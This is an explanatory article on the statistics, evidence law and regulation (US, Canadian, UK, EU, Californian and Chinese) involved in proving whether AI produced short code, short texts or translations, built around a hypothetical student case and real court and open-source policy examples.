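Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend building test sets from recipes instead of collecting finished texts. In Dana's course, the instructor would start with old student answers and leave one set unchanged. A model would correct the comments in a second set and repair one line in each function of a third, and chatbots would write a fourth set from scratch. This gives a separate flag rate for each way of working, and the instructor can run the recipes again when a new model appears. If the course rules don't make clear whether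 a model may correct comments, that set belongs in neither the permitted nor the prohibited group. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would add a recipe in which the student knows about the detector and takes easy steps to defeat it. Without one, the measured recall will overstate how often the detector catches the students the university most wants to catch.

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still have a nonzero error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With no false alarms in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is about 1%, and with none in 150 it is about 2%. To defend a likelihood ratio of 100 with a detector that has 90% recall, the examiner has to show a false positive rate below 0.9%, which takes about 330 human samples with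 no false alarms. A ratio of 1,000 takes about 3,300 samples, which is more old answers than most courses will ever have.

The trials also have to be independent. If 30 students wrote ten functions each and the detector is sensitive to personal style, the 300 functions may provide little more information than 30 independent trials.

The examiner should fix the cut-off before testing the disputed text. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia ask institutions to write down, before they see any cases, the rate of false accusations they will tolerate, because nobody can choose that number honestly once a particular person stands to gain or lose from it. The examiner should also decide in advance which verdicts count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that Pangram's false positive rate, like GPTZero's, was much higher when "mixed" verdicts counted as flags.

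### Letting the test abstain

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that where violations are rare, a procedure that returns "insufficient evidence" for short texts with no record of how they were produced is better than one that guesses, because most of the accusations it avoids would be false.

Abstaining on length alone leaves the other error rates intact, but if the detector abstains whenever its score is middling, "no verdict" becomes a third result, and the examiner has to count it. Suppose the detector gives these results for 100 chatbot answers and 100 old student answers:

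| Result | Chatbot answers | Student answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| No verdict | 40 | 48 | 0.83 |
| Clear | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |

The detector clears only half of all human answers, but a vendor who left out the abstentions could advertise 96% accuracy on them (50 out of 52). For Dana, "no verdict" would be close to neutral evidence, and a panel shouldn't treat it as a sign that the detector almost flagged the answer as AI-written.

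### Writers whom detectors misread

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some people. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI help made the essays look more human. Schnell explains that several early detectors relied on how predictable a text was to a language model, and people writing in a second language often choose common, predictable words.

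Those detectors are now obsolete, and Schnell also describes a 2024 study with the opposite result. Yang Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. The detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, and the researchers found no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers. They had sampled their data for that exam, while Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose tools on essays the tools weren't built for.

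In the more recent test by Park and colleagues, on non-native speakers' academic manuscripts, the error rate depended heavily on the kind of detector. Four simple detectors that measure word predictability flagged at least 99.8% of the human manuscripts as AI-written. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2%, a trained classifier called MAGE 16.7%, and Binoculars almost none. The study had no native speakers for comparison, so it can't show how many of these errors come from writing in a second language. All the manuscripts were human-written, so a low error rate doesn't show that a detector can recognize AI text, since one that never flagged anything would have scored 0%.

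The effect on an individual case can be large. Suppose one student in five in a course writes in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 17% of their honest work but 2% of everyone else's. Its overall false positive rate is 5%, as in the screening example. With 90% recall and a base rate of 10% in both groups, a flag is correct 37% of the time for second-language writers and 83% of the time for everyone else. A panel that used the overall false positive rate would estimate 67% for both groups.

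Mikros calls for validation that measures error and bias across different populations. The rule of three applies within each group, so if a course has old work from only 40 second-language writers and the detector flagged none of it, the detector's false positive rate for that group could still be about 7%.

### Mistakes that appear in reports

One error a reader can spot without redoing the statistics is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability that honest work is flagged with the probability that flagged work is honest. It usually takes the form "The detector wrongly flags only 5% of human work, so there is a 95% chance that the student used AI." In the screening example, which had the same 5% false positive rate, the chance was 67%. If a report gives a probability of AI use without mentioning a base rate, it almost certainly contains this mistake.

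Another mistake is to copy the percentage from the detector's screen without error rates, as in "the function is 87% likely to be AI-written". Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia object that such a score "asserts no proposition", so the accused person has nothing to rebut. Even a well-calibrated 87% depends on the mix of texts used to calibrate it. If the vendor used equal numbers of human and machine texts, 87% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 6.7, and in a class where 10% of submissions are AI-written, the probability is 43%. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend that the examiner state the estimated probability of a violation and its limits, such as weak calibration for texts under 300 words.

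When a report says "Three separate tools all identified the text as AI-generated," the strength of that evidence depends on how often the tools make the same mistakes. If each has a ratio of 18, the combined ratio is 5,832 if their errors are independent, but still 18 if they all make the same mistakes. The detectors tested on the 2023 essays were far from independent. Their average false positive rate was 61.3%, so with independent errors, all seven should have flagged at most about 3 of the 91 human-written essays, but they flagged 18. Even if all seven caught every machine-written essay, a unanimous verdict would have had a ratio of only about 5, because a fifth of the human essays received one as well. An examiner who wants to use three tools should run all three on the validation samples and count how often they flag the same human text.

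The hardest mistake to spot is choosing the detector after seeing the results. Of the 91 human essays, 89 were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors, so an accuser who kept trying tools would nearly always have found one that flagged the essay. The risk is smaller with better tools, but if five detectors have independent errors and a 5% false positive rate each, at least one of them will flag about 23% of human texts. The usual signs of this mistake are a single named tool with no reason given for choosing it, and a cut-off that differs from the vendor's default or from the one used in the validation test. The examiner should list every tool they ran on the text, in order, with every result.

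## What courts and disciplinary panels require

A careful report on Dana's function, one that gives a range of probabilities and lists every tool the examiner ran, could go before a university panel or a court. A panel follows the university's own rules and can usually consider whatever it finds relevant. A court applies the law of evidence when it has to decide who wrote a text, for example when a client sues a translator for passing off machine output as human work. The judge can then stop the jury from hearing an expert at all. If the panel finds against Dana and she sues, the court considers the narrower question of whether the university had a rational basis for its decision and followed its own procedures. It may never decide whether she used a chatbot.

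### How American courts screen experts

The oldest American test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case in which a federal appeals court refused to admit evidence from an early lie detector based on blood pressure. Under *Frye*, an expert's method must have gained general acceptance in its field. New York and several other states still use this test, so an examiner there mainly has to show that other specialists accept the method.

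The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts in 1993, when it decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a suit over a drug for morning sickness. Since then, federal judges have had to assess the reliability of a method themselves. The Court suggested five questions:

1. Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
2. Have other specialists reviewed it, and has it appeared in print?
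3. What is its known or potential error rate?
4. Do any standards control how people carry it out?
5. Does the field generally accept it?

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about an engineer's opinion on a burst tyre, the US Supreme Court held that judges must also check the reliability of testimony based on technical skill or experience, and that they may choose the questions that suit the kind of expertise. A translator who testifies that thirty years' experience lets her recognise machine output therefore faces the same scrutiny as a statistician.

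Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added that the party must show all this to be more likely than not. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule needed this addition because many courts had treated the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh instead of conditions for admitting the evidence. An AI detector can be reliable on essays but unreliable on a twelve-line date check, and under the amended rule a judge shouldn't leave that problem to the jury.

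### A style comparison, a code detector and a provider log

The five *Daubert* questions give different answers for the three main kinds of evidence in a case like Dana's:

| Question | Style comparison | Code detector | Provider log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested? | Yes, on texts averaging 167 tokens or more | Yes, mostly on contest code | The company can test its search on texts of known origin |
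| Reviewed? | Yes | Research tools, yes; a vendor may keep its method secret | The search method, yes; a company's own record-keeping, not necessarily |
| Error rate? | 5% to 30% of verdicts wrong, depending on the kind of text | Under 1% of human code flagged in familiar conditions, far more elsewhere | Depends on how many people write the same text |
| Standards? | Calibration methods, but no agreed passing score | Cut-offs differ between tools | The company's rules on storage and access |
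| Accepted? | In part, and mainly for longer texts | Not as proof of who wrote a short function | Courts routinely admit computer records |

In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), prosecutors wanted an FBI agent to testify, based on a comparison of writing style, that the defendant had written a set of threatening letters. The federal judge in New Jersey let the agent point out features that the letters shared with the defendant's known writing, but not give an opinion on who wrote them. The judge found that the method had no known error rate, no recognised standards and no meaningful peer review.

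An examiner can now answer much of that objection. Nini and colleagues' method has published error rates for several kinds of text, its scores can be calibrated, and the examiner can show which tokens raised or lowered them. With a thousand tokens of chat messages and a suitable reference population, there is a good case for admitting a likelihood ratio. The same analysis of Dana's notice would fail because 18 tokens are hardly enough data and nobody has measured an error rate at that length. Relevance is also a problem, since *Daubert* requires testimony to fit the question in dispute. That question is whether a machine wrote the notice, and a finding that it doesn't look like Dana's work only addresses whether she wrote it.

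The compromise in *Van Wyk* would work badly for formulaic text. An expert who only pointed out that Dana's notice and a chatbot's version both contain "may", "delete" and "thirty" would be correct and might well impress the jury. But the comparison means little unless the jury also hears how many of her classmates used the same words.

A code detector's score on its own should fail Rule 702. The instructor can't say what the score means for date checks, and if the vendor won't explain how the tool works, Dana's side can't test it. The examiner needs to show the judge a validation on the same exercise, with an error range. If the validation gave a ratio of 30, a judge could reasonably admit an opinion that a flag is about 30 times, and perhaps only 10 times, as probable for a chatbot's function as for a student's unaided one. An opinion that a chatbot wrote Dana's function would go beyond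 the data. In a *Frye* state, even the narrower opinion might fail, since specialists disagree about whether such detectors work outside the conditions they were trained on.

The provider log is the easiest evidence to get into court. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify that an electronic process produces accurate records, so the party offering them needs no live witness to prove they are genuine. Furman's committee warns that such a certificate covers authenticity but does not assure reliability. If the company reports a match from a similarity search, an expert should still explain how often the search matches text that did not come from its model. No expert is needed to read a conversation in which someone using Dana's account requests a date check and receives her twelve lines. Her lawyer would then argue about who was using the account, or whether she had pasted in her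 own function first.

### A detector's verdict without an expert

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, but how it applies is less clear when a non-expert reports a program's output. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin describes this gap in an article whose abstract appears in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. He gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator, which no American evidence rule squarely prevents. An instructor could similarly try to tell a jury that a detector rated a function 98% AI-written, without knowing how that figure was calculated.

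The federal committee on evidence rules, which Furman chairs, proposed to close the gap with a new Rule 707. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026. Under the draft, a party offering "machine-generated" evidence without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a person.

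Supporters of proposed FRE 707 wanted to stop parties from using software to avoid the questions a human expert would face. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorses the rule for this reason. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Grimm and Grossman (2026), a retired federal judge and a specialist in electronic evidence, wrote in January to support the rule after seeing how many comments were negative.

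A few commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet and wanted to see how AI developed. More of the criticism concerned the wording. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad, and the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that the term literally covers a computer printout. One witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) argued that the committee should write standards for machines instead of making judges adapt rules designed for human experts. The difficulty, Furman notes, is that a detector's result would then be subject to different rules depending on whether an expert presented it.

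Commenters also disagreed about whether AI output should be admissible only with an expert to explain it. Some thought that unbiased validation tests could establish reliability without one. The committee's revised draft of May 2026 ordinarily requires an expert but lets a judge accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". It also requires advance notice to the other side and replaces "machine-generated" with a definition of artificial intelligence taken from a 2020 federal law.

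The explanatory note to the revised draft lists what a judge would consider. In Dana's case, the instructor would have to show that the detector's training data represent student web code and that someone has validated the detector in circumstances similar to hers. The judge would also consider whether others could reproduce the result, whether people independent of the vendor had evaluated the detector, and whether Dana's side had enough information to challenge it. Few detectors can produce an explanation for their verdict on a particular function. Under the note, an expert can overcome that by describing the training and presenting validation studies with a low error rate, so the outcome would again depend on the old student answers.

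On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for a second round of comments and to consult technology and legal experts in the autumn first. Its parent body received the report at a June meeting. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the symposium set for October was to consider whether the rule is necessary. The group also wanted it to discuss whether the other side can meaningfully challenge an admitted AI result when there is no expert to cross-examine. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Federal judges will therefore have to handle AI detector results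 under the existing rules for the next few years.

Bellin proposes extending the hearsay rule, which generally bars witnesses from testifying about what another person told them, to statements by AI. Judges could then use the rule's existing exceptions to decide which statements to admit. The committee doubts that hearsay law suits the problem, since its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. The objection seems right for detectors. Knowing the tool's error rate on date checks would help Dana, but no exception to the hearsay rule requires it. Bellin's proposal would still help by preventing an instructor from simply repeating a chatbot's opinion that Dana's function looked AI-written.

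The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for suspected deepfakes, including fabricated text. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated a document would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the claim. The party relying on the document would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. That is a higher standard than the usual test for authenticity, so lawyers would have a reason to obtain a detector's flag on an inconvenient email. A flag on a two-sentence email should not be enough to meet the first requirement, given how often detectors flag human work of that length. A document can also be authentic even if AI wrote it. For example, a dismissal letter drafted by a chatbot is still the manager's if the manager had it drafted, signed it and sent it.

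### Ontario, and England and Wales

Ontario's proposed rules put more weight on whether a party discloses its use of AI. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes a draft from a committee chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers. The draft had gone to the province's attorney general by early November, and revised text was due that month. If a party acknowledges that AI produced some of its evidence, the court may ask which system it used, what data trained the system, what inputs and prompts the system received, and what shows that the result is valid and reliable. A party offering a detector's result in an authorship dispute would presumably face the same questions, since that result is also AI output.

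The draft doesn't give the other side a right to see the prompts, which may reveal a lawyer's strategy. The judge decides whether they must be disclosed, and may exclude the evidence if the party withholds them. Lauwers distinguishes between asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues and asking it to compare the worker's lack of productivity. An instructor who asks a chatbot "Did an AI write this?" gets a different answer from one who first lists the signs of AI, as happened when Orel and colleagues lengthened their prompt.

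The rule for undisclosed AI evidence is harsher, making material presumptively inadmissible once a court finds that it is AI-generated and that the party didn't disclose this. The rule is aimed mainly at fabricated video and audio, which the court may be able to examine for traces of editing. If it also applies to short documents, exclusion depends on a finding of AI authorship that tests of the wording can rarely support. A party who wanted to exclude a translated notice could pay for a detector report, and the other side would need the translator's drafts to answer it.

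Under the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021, the regulator issued a statutory code for England and Wales that took effect in October 2023. For the forensic activities it covers, providers must validate a method for its intended use before they rely on its results in the criminal courts, and a court may take a breach into account. A detector validated on essays wouldn't satisfy such a duty if the police used it on text messages.

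### Newby and Yang

University panels don't apply Rule 702 or a forensic code, but a student can ask a court to review what a panel did. Orion Newby was in his first semester at Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, when he handed in an essay for a world civilisation course in November 2024. A tutor from the university's programme for autistic students had helped him with it. His professor ran the essay through the detector Turnitin, which scored it 100% AI-generated, and reported him for misconduct. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors his parents had tried, which both put the chance of AI authorship at 0%.

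Adelphi's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby to say that he had expected the officer to make an independent decision, and advised him to object. The same officer rejected Newby's appeal. Newsday reports that a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, and that the family spent six figures on the case.

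In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) annulled the finding against Newby on January 28 and ordered the university to expunge it from his record. In her view, the professor's email undermined the accusation the officer had relied on. Adelphi's code of conduct promised students an adviser of their choice, and Newby hadn't had one. The officer hadn't considered the two contrary detector results. Finally, letting the officer hear an appeal against his own decision made the appeal meaningless.

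The judge's opinion contains no finding on whether Newby used AI or whether Turnitin is reliable, though CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found he had not used AI. Adelphi had argued in its court papers that Turnitin was reliable and accurate, and had cited the professor's ten years of experience with student essays. The judge did not need to decide whether that was true.

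The two contrary results were weak evidence, since parents can shop around for a detector as easily as accusers can. Adelphi's officer could have considered them and stated that reason for discounting them, but he ignored them. Refusing to look at the shared server's record of Dana's commits would be the equivalent mistake in her case.

The University of Minnesota won its case without relying on an AI detector. In 2024 it expelled Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, for using AI on an August exam that allowed class materials. According to Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, the faculty's evidence was that the answers didn't match his earlier writing style and contained ideas the course hadn't covered.

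Yang sued in federal court, which dismissed the case in October 2025. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* reports that he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full opportunity to present evidence and an appeal, which satisfied the constitutional right to due process. The court also considered his procedural claims premature because he hadn't used every remedy under Minnesota law. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the state's Court of Appeals then upheld the expulsion on February 2, 2026, because substantial evidence supported it. Under that standard, evidence is sufficient if a reasonable person could accept it as adequate, so the judges didn't have to be persuaded themselves that Yang had used AI.

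Minnesota had weak evidence that a machine wrote the student's answers. A mismatch with someone's earlier writing doesn't point to a machine, and a third-year doctoral student may well have read beyond the course. Yet Minnesota won and Adelphi lost, and the difference the courts described was mainly in how each university had treated the student. So a win in court doesn't show that a university's authorship evidence was good. Both disputes also concerned prose answers, which give a writer far more freedom than a date check or a cancellation notice.

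Universities also lose such cases in their own hearings. Washington State University found that 33% of its AI misconduct hearings failed because a detector result was the only evidence. Some of those students may have used AI, but the university didn't prove it. Steptoe, a law firm that advises universities, recommends treating a flag as a reason to follow up with the student and letting the student challenge the detector's reliability at the hearing.

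### Whether the tests can meet the standard of proof

Adelphi's code requires a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the violation is more likely than not. This is also the usual standard in American civil courts. Some serious civil matters require clear and convincing evidence, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't attach a number to either of these, but 75% and 95% will do for illustration. The table shows the likelihood ratio that the evidence as a whole must reach for each standard:

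| Base rate of AI use | More likely than not (over 50%) | Clear and convincing (75%) | Beyond reasonable doubt (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 361 |
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 171 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 7 | 44 |

For the function, the validated detector's ratio of 30 and the cautious figure of 10 meet the lowest standard at a base rate of 10%, but only 30 meets the middle standard. Neither reaches 95% at any base rate in the table. The detector with a ratio of 2.7 meets the lowest standard only if about 30% or more of students use AI on such exercises. If Dana's commits show her working through the problem, the case against her could fall below even the lowest standard.

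The translation classifiers' ratios for single English sentences, from 1.0 to 2.1, are too low to meet any standard in the table. Comparing the notice with classmates' versions might give a ratio of 8, just short of more likely than not at a base rate of 10%. At 30% it would meet the middle standard, but the panel would be expelling someone on the evidence of three word choices, "may", "delete" and "thirty".

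The lowest standard also allows many wrong findings. If a panel upheld 100 accusations that each had a 77% chance of being true, about 23 of the students would be innocent. Some universities may accept that risk when the penalty is a workshop, but the same proportion of wrongful expulsions is much harder to defend.

A high base rate causes a different problem. If 75% of a company's new code is AI-generated, a manager could argue, without examining a file, that it is more likely than not AI-generated, and could make the same case against every programmer. Courts have resisted this kind of reasoning. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a driver off the road in Massachusetts, and the defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus route on that street. The state's highest court held that the odds alone couldn't establish that the bus belonged to the company. An accuser should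 have evidence about the particular text or person, even when the base rate is high.

Records are the most realistic way to reach the stricter standards with a text this short. Suppose Dana's chatbot history shows that she received the twelve lines an hour before she committed them. If nearly every student who copied from a chatbot would have such a record, but only 1 honest student in 500 would, the ratio is close to 500, which exceeds every figure in the table. The panel would still have to ask Dana for her explanation, and the 1 in 500 figure would need evidence, such as chat histories that classmates agreed to share.

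## Writing accountability rules for code, short texts and translations

Because Dana's course forbids AI, her panel has to decide whether a chatbot wrote twelve lines of Python. If the course had required students to explain and change their code under supervision, nobody would have needed to know where the function came from. The wording of a rule determines what someone will later have to prove, and people often can't prove whether AI wrote a short piece of code or a translation.

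### What each kind of rule makes someone prove

Most rules on AI-made text take one of four forms:

| Rule | Who must act | What an enforcer has to prove | Where the proof can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider marking | The AI company | The company's system produces text without a detectable mark | Fresh output from the system |
| User disclosure | The person who used AI | The person used AI and kept quiet about it | Records, or an admission |
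| Ban | Everyone who contributes | The person used AI | Records, or an admission |
| Responsibility | Whoever submits or sells the work | The work is faulty, or nobody vouched for it | The work itself and the signature on it |

A regulator enforcing a marking rule can ask the system for a thousand long answers and count how many carry the mark, so it doesn't matter that a short text contains little evidence. Enforcing a ban or a disclosure rule, however, depends on the disputed text and any related records. A disclosure rule is as hard to enforce as a ban against someone who doesn't disclose their AI use, because the enforcer still has to show that the person used AI. But it serves honest people better than a ban, because they can use a model and report it.

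Responsibility rules avoid the problem of establishing authorship. If Dana's function accepts 30 February as a date, one test shows the fault, and whoever submitted the function is responsible for it.

### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

The broadest marking rule in Europe is Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the companies that offer an AI system under their own name, to put a detectable, machine-readable mark on the system's synthetic text, images, audio and video. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026), a mark without a means of detection does not comply. Content that mixes human and AI material also counts as synthetic, so a provider doesn't have to decide how much of a hybrid text its system wrote.

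A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Providers don't have to mark anything their systems generated before August. An unmarked text from October 2026 may therefore come from a system that was operating legally, even if the rule covers that kind of text.

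Article 50(2) puts no duty on Dana or her university. Article 50(4) requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The guidelines give a human-checked AI translation of a human-written article as an example of this exception. According to Freshfields, organisations that follow the EU's Code of Practice have to document how they organise such reviews but not each review. There may therefore be no record of whether anyone checked a particular translation.

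### Why code and translations fall outside the marking rule

Point 68 of the guidelines excludes several kinds of output from Article 50(2), including very short sequences of letters or numbers, such as a single word, an image caption or a button label. It also excludes source code, including configuration files and comments that form an integral part of a program. Point 92 lists AI-generated translations among the minor alterations that need no mark, along with spellchecking and format conversion. Summaries do need a mark, as do paraphrases that go beyond small corrections and change a text's style, structure and meaning.

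Dana's function and notice therefore both fall outside the rule, the function because it is source code and the notice because it is a translation. If a chatbot had written the notice from scratch in English, the rule would probably apply, since two full sentences are more than a label.

According to the European Commission, Article 50(2) exists so that people can tell AI content from other content and avoid being misled or manipulated. It doesn't target content that is unrelated to that aim and that people aren't meant to interpret or act on, such as source code, which is written for a computer to run. Translation is exempt on a different ground, the exception for systems that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

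In December 2025, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues asked for advice in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* on feasible ways to mark software and very short texts. They noted that a mark could make very short texts much less useful and suggested a minimum length as one solution. Code is excluded because of the law's purpose, not because it is hard to mark, so better watermarks would not bring it back under the rule.

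The reasoning fits code comments badly, since only people read them, and they are also the part of a program with the most room for a watermark. The exemption for translation also leaves a gap. Someone can reword an English paragraph by having a program translate it into Spanish and back. The result may differ from the original as much as a paraphrase does, but because each step is a translation, the provider could leave it unmarked under the wording of point 92.

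The exemptions don't forbid marking, and Claude's translations still carry a watermark. But a provider can legally leave AI-generated code or translations unmarked, so a missing mark doesn't rule out AI use. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read Article 50(2) more broadly.

### The Code of Practice

The Code that began with that December draft became final on 10 June 2026. It is voluntary, as the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains, but the Commission checks signatories mainly against the Code, which makes compliance easier to show. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged it adequate.

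For most content the Code requires at least two layers of marking, typically signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and only for passages longer than 200 tokens. Freshfields lists further measures that would help an examiner:

- Detection has to be free in principle. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run.
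- By 2 February 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared tool. An instructor would then no longer have to try each company's detector in turn.
- Signatories have to keep existing metadata marks, as far as is technically feasible, when their systems transform marked content. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, adds that their terms of use must forbid users to strip such marks deliberately.

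The drafters also dropped a common scheme from the first draft, under which organisations would have sorted published text into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". They made logging optional, although the first draft had required it where marks were insufficient and they had considered it suitable for text.

Bontcheva and colleagues had also proposed a provenance certificate, a signed statement from the provider that its system had generated a given text, which would have been valid for a text of any length. The certificate would have helped someone prove that a text was AI-made, but an accused student usually needs to prove the opposite. No provider can certify that a text did not come from another company's model.

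According to the European Commission (2026), the Code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models people can download and run themselves, are not on the list, and neither is the translation service DeepL. Providers who haven't signed must still comply with Article 50(2) and show by other means that they do.

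### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) covers only images, video and audio, so it does not apply to text, including code and translations. Its marking duties apply to generative AI services with more than a million monthly users, and the legislature postponed their start to 2 August 2026.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require services that write or edit text as a person would to add a visible label, which can go at the beginning or end of the passage. Files must also carry a label in their metadata. The measures contain no separate provision for program code or translation. A provider can supply a version without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep a log that includes information about the recipient for at least six months. That log could be more useful in a dispute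 than the visible label, which is lost when someone copies a single sentence.

The rules lead to different results for Dana's two artifacts, if a model had made both:

| Rule | The function | The translated notice |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | No mark required | No mark required |
| California, SB 942 | Not covered | Not covered |
| China's labelling measures | No specific provision | Probably needs a label, as text |
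| Linux kernel guidelines | Disclose | Disclose, if it were part of a contribution |

The last row comes from a software project, and it treats translation in the opposite way from the EU.

### Software projects that ban AI code

Several open-source projects forbid AI-generated contributions. The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned them in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, an operating system, decided that year to presume that such code is legally tainted, and its developers need written approval before they commit any. In June 2025 QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, announced that it would decline contributions it believed to contain AI output. In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted such code, but gives no count.

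QEMU's ban covers patches that its maintainers believe contain AI-generated content, so they can refuse one without proving anything. This suits a software project, which doesn't have to accept any patch, but it would be a poor rule for a university, where the person refused loses a place or a degree.

The legal basis for QEMU's ban is the Developer Certificate of Origin. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. QEMU's maintainers concluded that nobody can honestly certify this for AI output while its copyright status is unsettled. The Linux kernel project uses the same certificate but reached a different conclusion.

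### The Linux kernel's disclosure tag

At a summit in late 2025, Linux kernel developers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-made submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it.

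The Linux kernel's policy on AI-assisted contributions appeared with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. It barred AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, since only a person can certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, and that person takes full responsibility for the contribution. It also required patches made with AI help to carry an "Assisted-by" tag with the model's name and version.

The responsibility rule has lasted, but by July maintainers wanted to drop or weaken the tag. In a patch called *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, quoted in a reply by Pinchart (2026), Jeff Layton argued that not everyone followed the tagging rule, that the tag advertised AI companies for free, and that nobody had settled what the information was for. Corbet (2026), in *Coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, passed on a milder proposal to write only "Assisted-by: LLM" and mentioned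 that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags from patches before applying them.

In the mailing-list discussion of that proposal, one developer argued that the project should either enforce disclosure seriously or drop it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, at first wanted enforcement. He replied to the complaint about uneven compliance, "Then let's move to get people to follow it" (quoted by Stoakes, 2026, in the thread on Layton's patch).

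By October he had changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the forthcoming Linux 7.3 carried the tag, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected restrictions on AI by comparing them to a ban on compilers, which turn source code into something a machine can run. The current version of *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation no longer contains the tag.

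Nobody knows the true share of AI-assisted commits, so the number the tag missed is also unknown. If the share was 40%, the figure GitHub gives for pull requests on its platform, then the tag appeared on a quarter of AI-assisted commits, and a maintainer who assumed that untagged commits were human work would have been wrong about a third of them.

Contributors also had an incentive not to disclose AI use. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, a maintainer may give a disclosed patch extra scrutiny or a lower priority, or reject it. Suppose that disclosure delays a contributor by one day on average, and that getting caught in a lie is as bad as a 20-day delay. Staying silent is then better for the contributor unless the chance of getting caught exceeds 1 in 20. For a short patch with no telltale slip, the chance is probably lower.

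Although the tag was dropped, the guidelines still ask contributors to report which tools they used, for which parts, and with what prompts. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report by the news site LWN that maintainers want this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, and not in the permanent record of changes. This helps the reviewer who reads the email but is less useful to someone who wonders about one line five years later.

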